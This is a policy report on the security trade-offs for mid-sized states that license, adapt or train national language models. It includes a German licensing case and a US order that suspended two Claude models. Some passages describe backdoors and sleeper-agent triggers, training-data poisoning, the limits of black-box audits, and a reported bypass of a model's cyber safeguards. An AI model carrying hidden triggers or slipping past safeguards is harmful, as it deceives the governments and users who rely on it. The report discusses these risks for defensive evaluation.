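# National language models in mid-sized states: the security trade-offs of licensing, adapting and training

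## Three ways to get a national language model, and what can go wrong with each

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A national language model is one that a government funds or commissions for its own languages, administration or security needs. Governments outside the United States and China have started several dozen since 2023. Many of these governments run mid-sized states, meaning states with the money and institutions for a national AI programme but no company at the AI frontier. Policy writers usually call such states "middle powers". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a study from the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders in AI but still want to influence its development and use.

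A mid-sized state can license a closed foreign model, adapt a foreign model that anyone may download, or train its own. All three routes leave it dependent on outsiders, but they differ in who those outsiders are and how much harm they could do before anyone in the government noticed.

### Why governments want one

The most obvious reason to want a national model is language. English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a large open archive of web pages, while Arabic accounts for less than 1 per cent, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). A model trained on little text in a language tends to handle it badly. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names Khmer, Burmese and Lao as languages that many downloadable models barely covered. This guide for governments, written by a group that includes builders of the Singaporean and Swiss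 national models, also concedes that where global companies already serve a language well, buying gives strong results for little effort. The language argument is therefore much stronger for Lao than for German.

An official who pastes a tax file into a remote service sends confidential data outside the government's network. Keeping the servers in the country does not fully protect that data, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about the law, even among US allies, and cites a November 2025 Canadian government white paper that describes foreign legal claims on data stored in Canada as a risk to the country's sovereignty.

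General-purpose models can fall back on the legal assumptions of large jurisdictions, so their answers about tenancy or benefits may be wrong in the user's country. Building locally does not guarantee reliable answers either. Lu and colleagues point to New York City's own legal chatbot, which cost more than $600,000 and closed after giving unreliable advice.

The last motive is continuity of supply. A vendor can raise prices, alter a model or suspend it, and the major vendors retire most versions within months to about a year. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two Claude models, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites as proof that the risk is real. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks "sovereign AI", or government-backed efforts to build domestic AI capacity. Its *Sovereign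 AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) attributes the growing number of countries that train their own models to fear of a cut-off.

### How developers make a model

A model begins as a large set of random numbers. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, computers run trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model and adjust the numbers slightly whenever it predicts the next token badly. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Pretraining Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights from the American company Meta, took about 6.4 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one specialised chip working for one hour). Published prices, such as the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, often cover only the final training run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate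 by the research group Epoch AI that computing for the whole development effort costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as that run.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen data. It teaches the model to follow instructions, to refuse some requests, or to write in the style of a tax office. To add a new language, developers often continue pretraining on raw text before they fine-tune. Adapting a model this way takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION team extended a Llama model with 70 billion weights using about 76,000 GPU hours, a little over 1 per cent of what Meta had used for Llama 3 70B. Distillation also saves work. Developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. The distilled model can inherit habits from its teacher even if its weights are entirely new.

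Finally, somebody has to run the model on servers that load its weights and compute its answers. The operator of those servers can see users' questions and decides which version of the model replies. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) notes that a state can seek control over training, over running, or over both. It adds a warning that applies to every route: a model that starts under national control can drift back into foreign dependence through later updates and connections to outside services, unless someone keeps governing how it changes.

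### What the state holds on each route

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights. Customers normally use the model remotely through an API, a connection that lets their software send questions and receive answers. When a state licenses a closed model, a foreign company does the pretraining and most or all of the fine-tuning, and usually runs the model too. The state holds a contract, an access key and its own records of what it asked. Some vendors offer a dedicated installation inside a government-approved cloud, which keeps the data in a controlled environment and stops the model version from changing unexpectedly, but the state still has only a licence to use the model.

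With an open-weight model, the state downloads the weights, usually without the training data or the full training code, and uses them as a base model that it trains further to make its own. The state controls how the model is run and any later fine-tuning, but the developer has already done the pretraining, and any fine-tuning before release, abroad. Lu and colleagues class this as a form of building, since the government ends up with full control of the adapted weights. For security, it deserves its own category, because the state is running billions of weights that it did not produce and whose origin it cannot reconstruct.

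A state that trains from scratch starts from random weights rather than another model's. It ends up with the weights, the data, the code and the logs of the training run. If it publishes all of these, the model is fully open. The state can do every stage of the work domestically, but the chips nearly always come from abroad, and so does a great deal of text written by strangers that goes into the training data.

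### Four questions to ask of any national model

The three routes differ in whom the state must trust. A state that licenses a model must trust the vendor and the vendor's government for as long as the contract runs. A state that adapts existing weights must trust what the base model's developer did up to the day of the download. A state that trains its own model must trust its engineers, its chip suppliers and, less obviously, everyone whose writing ends up in the training data.

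The main tampering risk is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The Tony Blair Institute mentions such "sleeper agents" among the risks of foreign models, along with models that are more likely to suggest insecure code to geopolitical adversaries. A closed model's vendor could add a backdoor at any time, including after the state has finished testing. The developer of an open-weight model has to add it before release and cannot alter copies that others have already downloaded, but fine-tuning on clean local data is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Training a model at home excludes the foreign developer, but attackers could still poison the training data by planting material that changes how the finished model behaves. They need only a way to get text into the training data, not access to the laboratory, and experiments have succeeded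 with as few as 250 planted documents.

An audit is an independent check of a model, and how deep a state's audit can go depends on its access to the model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) names three levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model questions and study its answers. With white-box access, the auditor also has the weights and can watch the intermediate calculations. Outside-the-box access covers the whole training record, including data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

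*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that when testers see only a system's answers, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst it can do. Backdoors are especially hard to find this way, because the model behaves normally until someone happens on the trigger. Evaluators of remote services have also found providers updating models in the middle of a test, or switching to weaker versions under heavy load without telling anyone, so the results describe a model that customers may no longer be getting. In January 2026 the leading companies rarely if ever gave outside evaluators training data or model internals, and a mid-sized state with a standard contract should not expect better access.

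A state that downloads and adapts an open-weight model can investigate it more closely, but it still lacks full "white-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reserves that term for an investigator, typically the model's owner, who has the weights, the training data and details of the training process. The state can compare the weights before and after its own fine-tuning and look for suspicious internal activity, but it cannot trace an odd behaviour to the document that caused it without the full training record. Even with that record, auditors have to search and sample, because pretraining collections now run to some 15 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read.

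Revocation, the withdrawal of access to a model by its supplier or its supplier's government, directly threatens licensed models. Nobody can recall weights that a state has downloaded to its own servers, but the developer can decline to publish the next version, and the state's copy then slowly goes out of date. A home-trained model is vulnerable through its hardware instead. The American company NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index behind CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds it hard to envision any such project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

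### How many states have taken each route

The best count comes from that same index, which covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China. With data to January 2026, it listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, most of them data centres and other computing infrastructure. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), Chavez, who co-wrote the index, analysed the 50 language-model projects. Forty disclose their method: 17 train from scratch, 19 build on an existing open-weight base and 4 do both. Some of the 23 projects that use an existing base use several, which makes 36 cases in total. Llama accounts for 14 of these, the French company Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen for 5. Of the 50 projects, 43 have released their own models' weights in some form or have announced that they will.

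An update with data to June 2026 raises the total to 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union, including about 63 model projects. Llama is still the base for 14 of these, now out of 25 that disclose one. Projects in five countries, including Egypt and Singapore, now use Qwen. CNAS counts 21 from-scratch projects, more than double the number at the end of 2024. That is about a third of the model projects, but the think tank's August commentary puts the share at about 40 per cent. Including four mixed projects would produce the higher figure, though CNAS does not explain the difference. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models are small, with fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

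These counts leave out nearly all licensing. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes contracts that mainly buy access to commercial AI, and governments often keep such contracts confidential anyway. The index therefore cannot show whether more states build models than buy access to them. The label "trained from scratch" means only that a project trained new base weights, and a foreign model may have generated some of the training text.

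### The dispute over whether to build

Those who favour building at home see dependence itself as the danger. South Korea's lead AI strategist, cited by Chatham House, wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. The more persuasive argument for building at home is that people learn to train models by training them, so a country that waits for costs to fall may find it harder to catch up even after they do. Lu and colleagues, who recommend no single route, call this a "capability debt".

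A second camp accepts dependence and wants to manage it. The Tony Blair Institute argues that self-sufficiency is too expensive and slow for most countries, and that going without the best systems is itself a threat to sovereignty. It still wants states to keep fallback capacity for critical services, and warns against adopting foreign systems wholesale without being able to modify or audit them. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", meaning written terms of access, staff who can evaluate foreign systems, and a way to exit if relations worsen. It also considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on closed ones. Brookings proposes that middle powers pool their large training runs, and notes that cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for paying to reproduce another general-purpose model.

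Some critics call national models a poor use of public money. Vota (2025), in *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap*, compares government budgets with the more than $100 billion that four American companies spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in six months of 2024. He guesses that perhaps 10 per cent of uses need local control. He is writing mainly about poorer countries with more urgent spending priorities, and recommends that they fine-tune open models for local needs, which is the adaptation route.

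The camps disagree less than their language suggests. Vota exempts national security and sensitive government functions from his objection, and those are among the uses for which mid-sized states most want their own model. The camps still disagree about how much work is that sensitive and whether a downloaded foreign model is safe enough to do it. The second question depends on tampering and auditing, which the policy papers cover in a few sentences at most.

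## Germany: licensing a closed American model on locally run servers

On 24 September 2025 the German software company SAP and the American developer OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service that would bring OpenAI's models to the German public sector. OpenAI (2025) promised to launch it in 2026 for governments, administrations and research institutions, for uses including records management and the analysis of administrative data. An SAP subsidiary would run the service from Germany, which answers the most familiar objection to licensing, that confidential files leave the country.

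### Who would own each part

The data centres belong to Delos Cloud, which SAP founded to serve German public bodies. Delos runs a separate copy of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. According to Delos Cloud's *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024), Delos owns the infrastructure, is responsible for the platform and licenses its products to agencies. Microsoft supplies the technology, and Arvato Systems, an IT company in the Bertelsmann group, provides the staff who run it day to day. Germany's secrecy rules require a German operating company with security-cleared German staff, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) requires that all administrative data stay in Germany during processing. Delos wants the platform to handle even classified documents.

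SAP plans to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI work. Neither SAP nor OpenAI has named the GPU manufacturer, but the chips are almost certainly American-designed.

The weights remain OpenAI's property. The two companies have not explained how the models will reach Delos's servers. Presumably OpenAI or Microsoft will load copies of the weights onto the German chips, since SAP would otherwise have little reason to buy so many. Delos would still hold those copies under licence, and neither company has announced any right for Delos or the BSI to examine them. The buildings and machines are therefore German-owned, but the cloud software and the model remain American.

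### A launch that has not happened

The service does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. The cloud it would run on is also behind schedule. In September 2024 Delos expected to offer the first Azure services for evaluation in the first half of 2025 and Office 365 in the second. In July 2026 BTW Media, a small trade outlet, reviewed SAP's releases and found that the data centres had been in "final preparation" in January and that the state theatre in Stuttgart had begun a pilot of Office 365 and selected Azure services in May. The catalogue in european.cloud's *Delos Cloud* lists more than fifty Azure services, including a search tool for AI applications, but no OpenAI model. On an undated product page, SAP describes its own public-sector offerings as coming "soon" to Delos.

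The Delos platform also needs federal approval. heise online's *SAP: Two billion euros for sovereign clouds* reports that the government planned to continue its review, with the BSI's help, until the end of 2026, and that agencies may book services only if the result is positive. That left almost no time for a federal launch in 2026. Direct federal contracts with OpenAI can be tiny. The Bundestag's *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen* (2026), which contains the government's answers to questions from Left party members, lists a one-year contract at the federal migration office worth €277.71.

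Estonia's national licence is already running. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT Edu, the education version of ChatGPT, to upper-secondary schools under an agreement announced in February 2025. The schools use it through a programme called AI Leap, which began with the 2025 school year. Estonia got its service much sooner than Germany because it bought an ordinary product that runs on the vendor's own infrastructure. Homework needs less protection than a tax file, so the Estonian licence is weak evidence about whether a ministry could safely do the same.

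### One confidential file, step by step

Suppose an official in a finance ministry asks the German service to summarise a confidential file on a company suspected of tax fraud. SAP and OpenAI have published no technical description of the service, so this account relies on how Delos's cloud is set up and on how hosted models generally work.

The file is sent encrypted from the official's computer to a Delos data centre. German law applies to it in both places. The ministry's own systems normally record who sent the request and when.

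At the data centre, a server decrypts the file because the model needs readable text. The contents stay unencrypted in the server's memory while the model writes the summary, so disk encryption does not protect them then. Anyone with administrator rights over the running machine could in principle copy the text. The largest practical gain from local hosting is that on Delos these administrators would be Arvato's cleared staff, rather than the vendor's employees as on an ordinary API.

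The service then leaves records, which for billing must include at least the account, the time and the amount of text. The operator may also keep the full question and answer to detect misuse or trace faults. A court can only demand records that still exist, so a stored copy of the tax file would matter far more than a billing entry. SAP and OpenAI have not said what they will keep or for how long. A ministry should settle both points in the contract before it sends anything sensitive.

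Data can also leave through maintenance. According to european.cloud, Delos is physically separate from Microsoft's Azure, and the BSI monitors and controls outgoing traffic, including telemetry, the technical data that software sends back to its maker. The same author asks whether Microsoft staff will help with troubleshooting. If they do, a diagnostic file could contain fragments of whatever was in the machine's memory, including the tax file. Without their help, Delos has to repair a very complex system that other people wrote.

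### What an American order could reach

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to give them to American investigators, arguing that a US warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland, and the case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Act in 2018. The Act requires providers of communications or remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need a legal order, which for the contents of messages and files generally means a judge's warrant based on probable cause. The Act concerns criminal investigations, and American intelligence agencies collect data under other laws.

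Orders under the Act can go to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States to fall under the jurisdiction of American courts, as well as to companies with headquarters there, although Chatham House follows a common shorthand and mentions only the latter. A provider can object that disclosure would break another country's law, but the Act's procedure for this objection covers only the laws of countries that have signed a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. Germany had no such agreement when SAP and OpenAI announced their service. Without such an agreement, an American judge may weigh the conflict under older case law, with no guaranteed result, and the provider may have to break either American law or European data-protection law.

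Control of the data therefore matters more than its location. If Microsoft ran the service from a data centre in Frankfurt, an American warrant could reach the tax file there just as it could in Virginia. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* raises the CLOUD Act because the German service runs on Azure, but this concern applies more to Azure when Microsoft operates it than to Delos. Microsoft does not control a customer's files merely because it wrote the software. If the separation works as Delos intends, Microsoft and OpenAI would have no customer files to hand over.

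SAP is a harder case because its shares trade in New York and it has a large American business (SAP, 2025). An American prosecutor could serve an order on SAP and argue that, as the parent company, it controls the data of its subsidiary Delos. The outcome would depend on whether SAP has the legal right or the practical ability to obtain files from Delos, and no court seems to have ruled on an arrangement like this one. Delos is subject to German jurisdiction, as it says, but an American court could still claim jurisdiction over SAP.

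In its published policy on third-party access to its cloud services, SAP (2025) promises to review every request, redirect it where the law allows, and notify the customer before disclosing anything, so that the customer can consent, object or seek a protective order. If the requesting authority forbids notice, SAP promises to challenge the request if it is "invalid or unlawful under applicable laws". That promise might not cover a valid American order with a valid gag attached. Technical measures would protect the ministry better. Delos could arrange its systems so that nobody at SAP can retrieve customer files, and delete questions and answers as soon as the official has the summary.

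### What the ministry cannot check

The ministry could keep the file secret and still not know whether the model's answer is sound. With only black-box access, it could not inspect the model for a backdoor or trace a mistaken rule of German tax law to the documents the model learned it from. Loading the weights in Germany would not change this unless the licence also allowed German experts to examine them.

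A customer also cannot easily tell whether the model has changed between two dates. The usual method is to ask the same questions again and compare the answers, but a model's wording is partly random, so some answers differ even when nothing has changed. Small changes are also easy to miss. If an update spoils one answer in a hundred, a test with 300 typical questions has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one spoiled answer. If it spoils one in a million, the ministry needs about three million questions for the same chance. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase is even harder to detect this way.

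Local hosting could solve part of this problem. If Delos held the weights as a file, it could compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes when any part of the file changes. Matching hashes in March and September would show that the weights were the same on both dates, but not that they were trustworthy in March. The ministry would also need hashes for the surrounding software, since a vendor can change a model's answers by altering its hidden instructions or content filters without changing the weights. SAP and OpenAI have not announced any such check, though it would be easy to require one.

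### What it can check, and how far that goes

A ministry can negotiate a contract that fixes the model version for a set period, requires notice before any change, bans training on the ministry's data and gives the ministry access to the logs. It can also test the model itself, with only black-box access, on a few hundred real cases whose answers its own lawyers have verified. If it kept the cases secret from the vendor and repeated the test after every update, the results would show whether the model handles German tax law well enough for daily work.

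The ministry's own tests cannot reveal every risk, and for the rest it has to rely on the developer's published safety reports. The developer decides what goes into those reports, and the ministry cannot check their account of training or internal tests. Hiring a specialist would not solve this by itself, because the leading companies rarely give outside evaluators access to their models, as Brundage and colleagues found. The ministry would have to negotiate that access as part of the licence.

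### The case for licensing anyway

Licensing gives a state access to the strongest models, which is decisive for some work. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, distinguishes tasks for which "good enough" AI will do from the smaller number that need frontier models. Even countries that meet most of their needs with open models may want assured access to the best closed ones for those few tasks. These plausibly include defending government networks against attackers who use frontier models, but probably not summarising a tax file.

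A large vendor also employs a professional security team that few ministries could match. When researchers find a way around the model's safety rules, the vendor can fix the flaw once, on its own servers, for every customer. It can also look for misuse across the traffic of millions of users and recognise an attack that any one ministry would see only as a single odd request.

Some of these advantages depend on connections that a sovereign cloud restricts. On Delos, the authorities audit updates before they go live, and european.cloud asks how current the software will stay as a result. An audit makes it harder for a vendor to slip in a harmful change, but it also delays urgent repairs. If OpenAI cannot see German officials' questions, it cannot spot a compromised account, and Delos has to build its own team to monitor misuse or go without. BTW Media reports that Delos charges 15 per cent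 above Microsoft's German list prices for its Microsoft services. The price of the OpenAI service is not public.

The people building the service openly accept this compromise. Möser, an Arvato consultant writing about OpenAI for Germany, says the decisive factor is a balance between keeping control and being able to act, "not maximum isolation". In a submission in the Bundestag lobby register, critics accuse the IT Planning Council, where the federal and state governments coordinate their technology, of presenting Delos as more sovereign than it is.

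### Repackaged dependence

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI made a broader version of this criticism in a July 2026 report. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) summarises their argument that sovereign offers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI often leave countries as dependent on American technology as before. Countries gain more control over where their data is stored and whose law applies, but not over the underlying technology.

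The German plan fits that description closely. But the criticism is somewhat unfair about confidentiality, because location and jurisdiction are a large part of what the finance ministry needs for its tax file. Cleared German operators and a cloud cut off from Microsoft would be a real improvement on an ordinary API. The HAI researchers are right about supply, because Delos cannot write the next version of Azure or train a replacement for OpenAI's model.

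Delos has at least prepared for disruptions to Microsoft's services. According to european.cloud, the platform can keep running without software updates in a crisis. Delos Cloud (2025) also announced an agreement with Microsoft to keep services going if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, and a pact with Bleu, which plays a similar role in France. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* lists military conflict and cyberattacks among the emergencies in which Delos and Bleu would help each other. Under the Microsoft agreement, certain customers could move their work to Delos. BTW Media points out that such a move would need spare capacity, compatible software and rehearsals, and that an untested plan can't be relied on.

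The German government's answers to the Left party show what adding an AI service could put at risk. The party said Microsoft had blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in May 2025 after President Trump sanctioned him, and asked what would happen if Washington sanctioned German officials. The government replied that its standard federal workstation does not depend on cloud services, so nobody can block its Windows accounts in that way. It aims to provide this workstation for 240,000 federal jobs by 2032. The digital ministry added that it does not know how the other ministries' existing systems are built.

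That defence would weaken if officials came to rely on a licensed model for their daily files. Delos might be able to keep an old copy of Azure running for months after a cut-off. But its legal right to keep running OpenAI's model would depend on American law and on a licence that the companies have not published.

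## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to two Claude models

In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreigners from the two newest Claude models for 18 days. Anthropic, the American company that develops them, could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Germany's licensed service has not opened, so nobody can say how it would fare if the US government restricted the model it uses.

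### From selective release to general sale

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to about fifty organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, the White House soon blocked a plan to extend the programme to 120 organisations, citing national security and limited computing capacity.

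Foreign governments were therefore already worried about access before the June order. Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access to Mythos. A Singaporean minister told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access and could not count on getting future frontier models early. Anthropic did expand access somewhat. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (The Nightly, 2026) quotes a company statement that organisations in "more than 15 countries" had Mythos before the order, including some that run power, water and health services.

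On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing members. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, which by itself would have troubled a ministry with confidential tax files.

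### The letter of 12 June

Amazon researchers bypassed part of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws. The government learned of their report. At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He said he feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

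The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Anthropic apologised in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said that all its other models would stay available. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that analysts at the National Security Agency, the main US signals-intelligence service, also lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions.

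The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the weakness made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem.

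Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers read the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was. Foreign customers lost access even though they had no part in the dispute.

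### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved recipients as American organisations, so this first easing did little for allies. In the same period OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that the government's caution extended beyond its feud with Anthropic.

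The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved organisations. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to expand access for Glasswing's other American and foreign members.

In return, according to DW, Anthropic promised to find and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. A foreign ministry using Claude should assume that Anthropic may tell American officials about traffic that looks like an attack, even if it comes from the ministry's own security testers.

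The restored service was also slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also block harmless coding requests more often. A customer who had tested Fable 5 on 11 June would have needed to test it again in July.

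### A licence requirement by private letter

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

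Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can reportedly do. But the law firm knows of no precedent for applying the second power to all foreigners worldwide.

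It was also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under American law, a company exports technology when it ships a chip or sends source code abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". A remote user of Fable 5 receives only its answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the department clearly had that power already.

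The government's best answer is probably that access allows distillation, which may give away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument, noting that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rules exempt finished programs. Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He thinks it could plausibly treat certain dangerous outputs as controlled technology, but that banning all foreign use would require proof that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

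On 23 June Legion, a legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted it a week later, so the case may never settle the legal question. The legal doubts made no difference to customers, because Anthropic obeyed within hours. A company facing criminal penalties will normally comply with an order before challenging it, and a ministry abroad has no say in that decision.

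### Why another company's cloud gave no protection

The many organisations that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost the models at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the duty to obtain a licence fell on Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) stresses this point. Buying the same model through two clouds protects a ministry if one cloud fails, but both depend on the same developer's permission to supply it. Cloud customers may have waited longer for the models to return, since Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July but promised only to re-enable the three big clouds as quickly as possible.

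A ministry could also have depended on Fable 5 without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check for the models inside coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents, some of which switch to the newest version by themselves. Running the model on servers in Frankfurt would not have helped, because the order restricted access based on who used the model, regardless of where it ran.

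An arrangement like Germany's would differ if OpenAI actually placed copies of its weights on Delos's separate machines, because OpenAI might then be unable to switch them off. But Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export-control law, because they are the technology itself. The US government could therefore block delivery of the next version on firmer legal ground than it had in June. Lutnick's letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a similar order might restrict what Delos could do with copies it already held.

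### What allied governments said, and what they obtained

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reports. He warned that American AI firms could lose value if access went on and off like a light switch, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, also reports Macron's argument that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment.

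Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported reactions from British and German politicians. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Britain's AI minister called AI capability the central question for national defence. A German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, much as Brookings has proposed for middle powers. The European Commission had already published a plan on 3 June for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services and AI over ten years, but had not confirmed where the money would come from.

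The main diplomatic response was a proposal for a "trusted partners" scheme, under which selected countries or companies could use advanced American models for cyber defence. G7 leaders discussed it at Evian, and Macron expected progress within weeks, but the summit ended without agreement on it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the talks as attempts to renegotiate access. ChinaTechNews' *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that by early July Washington had allowed more allied participation in Glasswing, but European governments were still demanding access before that month's NATO summit.

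No ally appears to have obtained a binding guarantee by early September. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped to examine Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 to test before launching that model on 1 September. Similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links this to fears of growing protectionism among American developers. If a close intelligence ally with its own respected testing institute can lose early access, other mid-sized states should not rely on goodwill.

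### Frontier access as part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, begin their August 2026 argument with attackers' use of AI. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used a Claude coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. By May 2026 both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish.

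Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws first. In July 2025 a Google agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about, and the developers repaired it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to strong models is therefore becoming part of national cyber defence. The June cutoff showed that another government can withdraw that access within days. Attackers would not necessarily lose anything, because they can strip the safeguards from open-weight models or misuse closed ones through ordinary accounts, as the group in 2025 did. A state could then lose the frontier model it used for defence and still face attacks that use near-frontier models.

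The argument is better as a forecast than as an account of present losses. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords, and that a state with little money would almost certainly buy more protection today by fixing those than by training a model. They also concede that they are generalising from a single cut-off, and that much of the evidence about AI-run attacks comes from one company's account of how criminals and spies misused its product.

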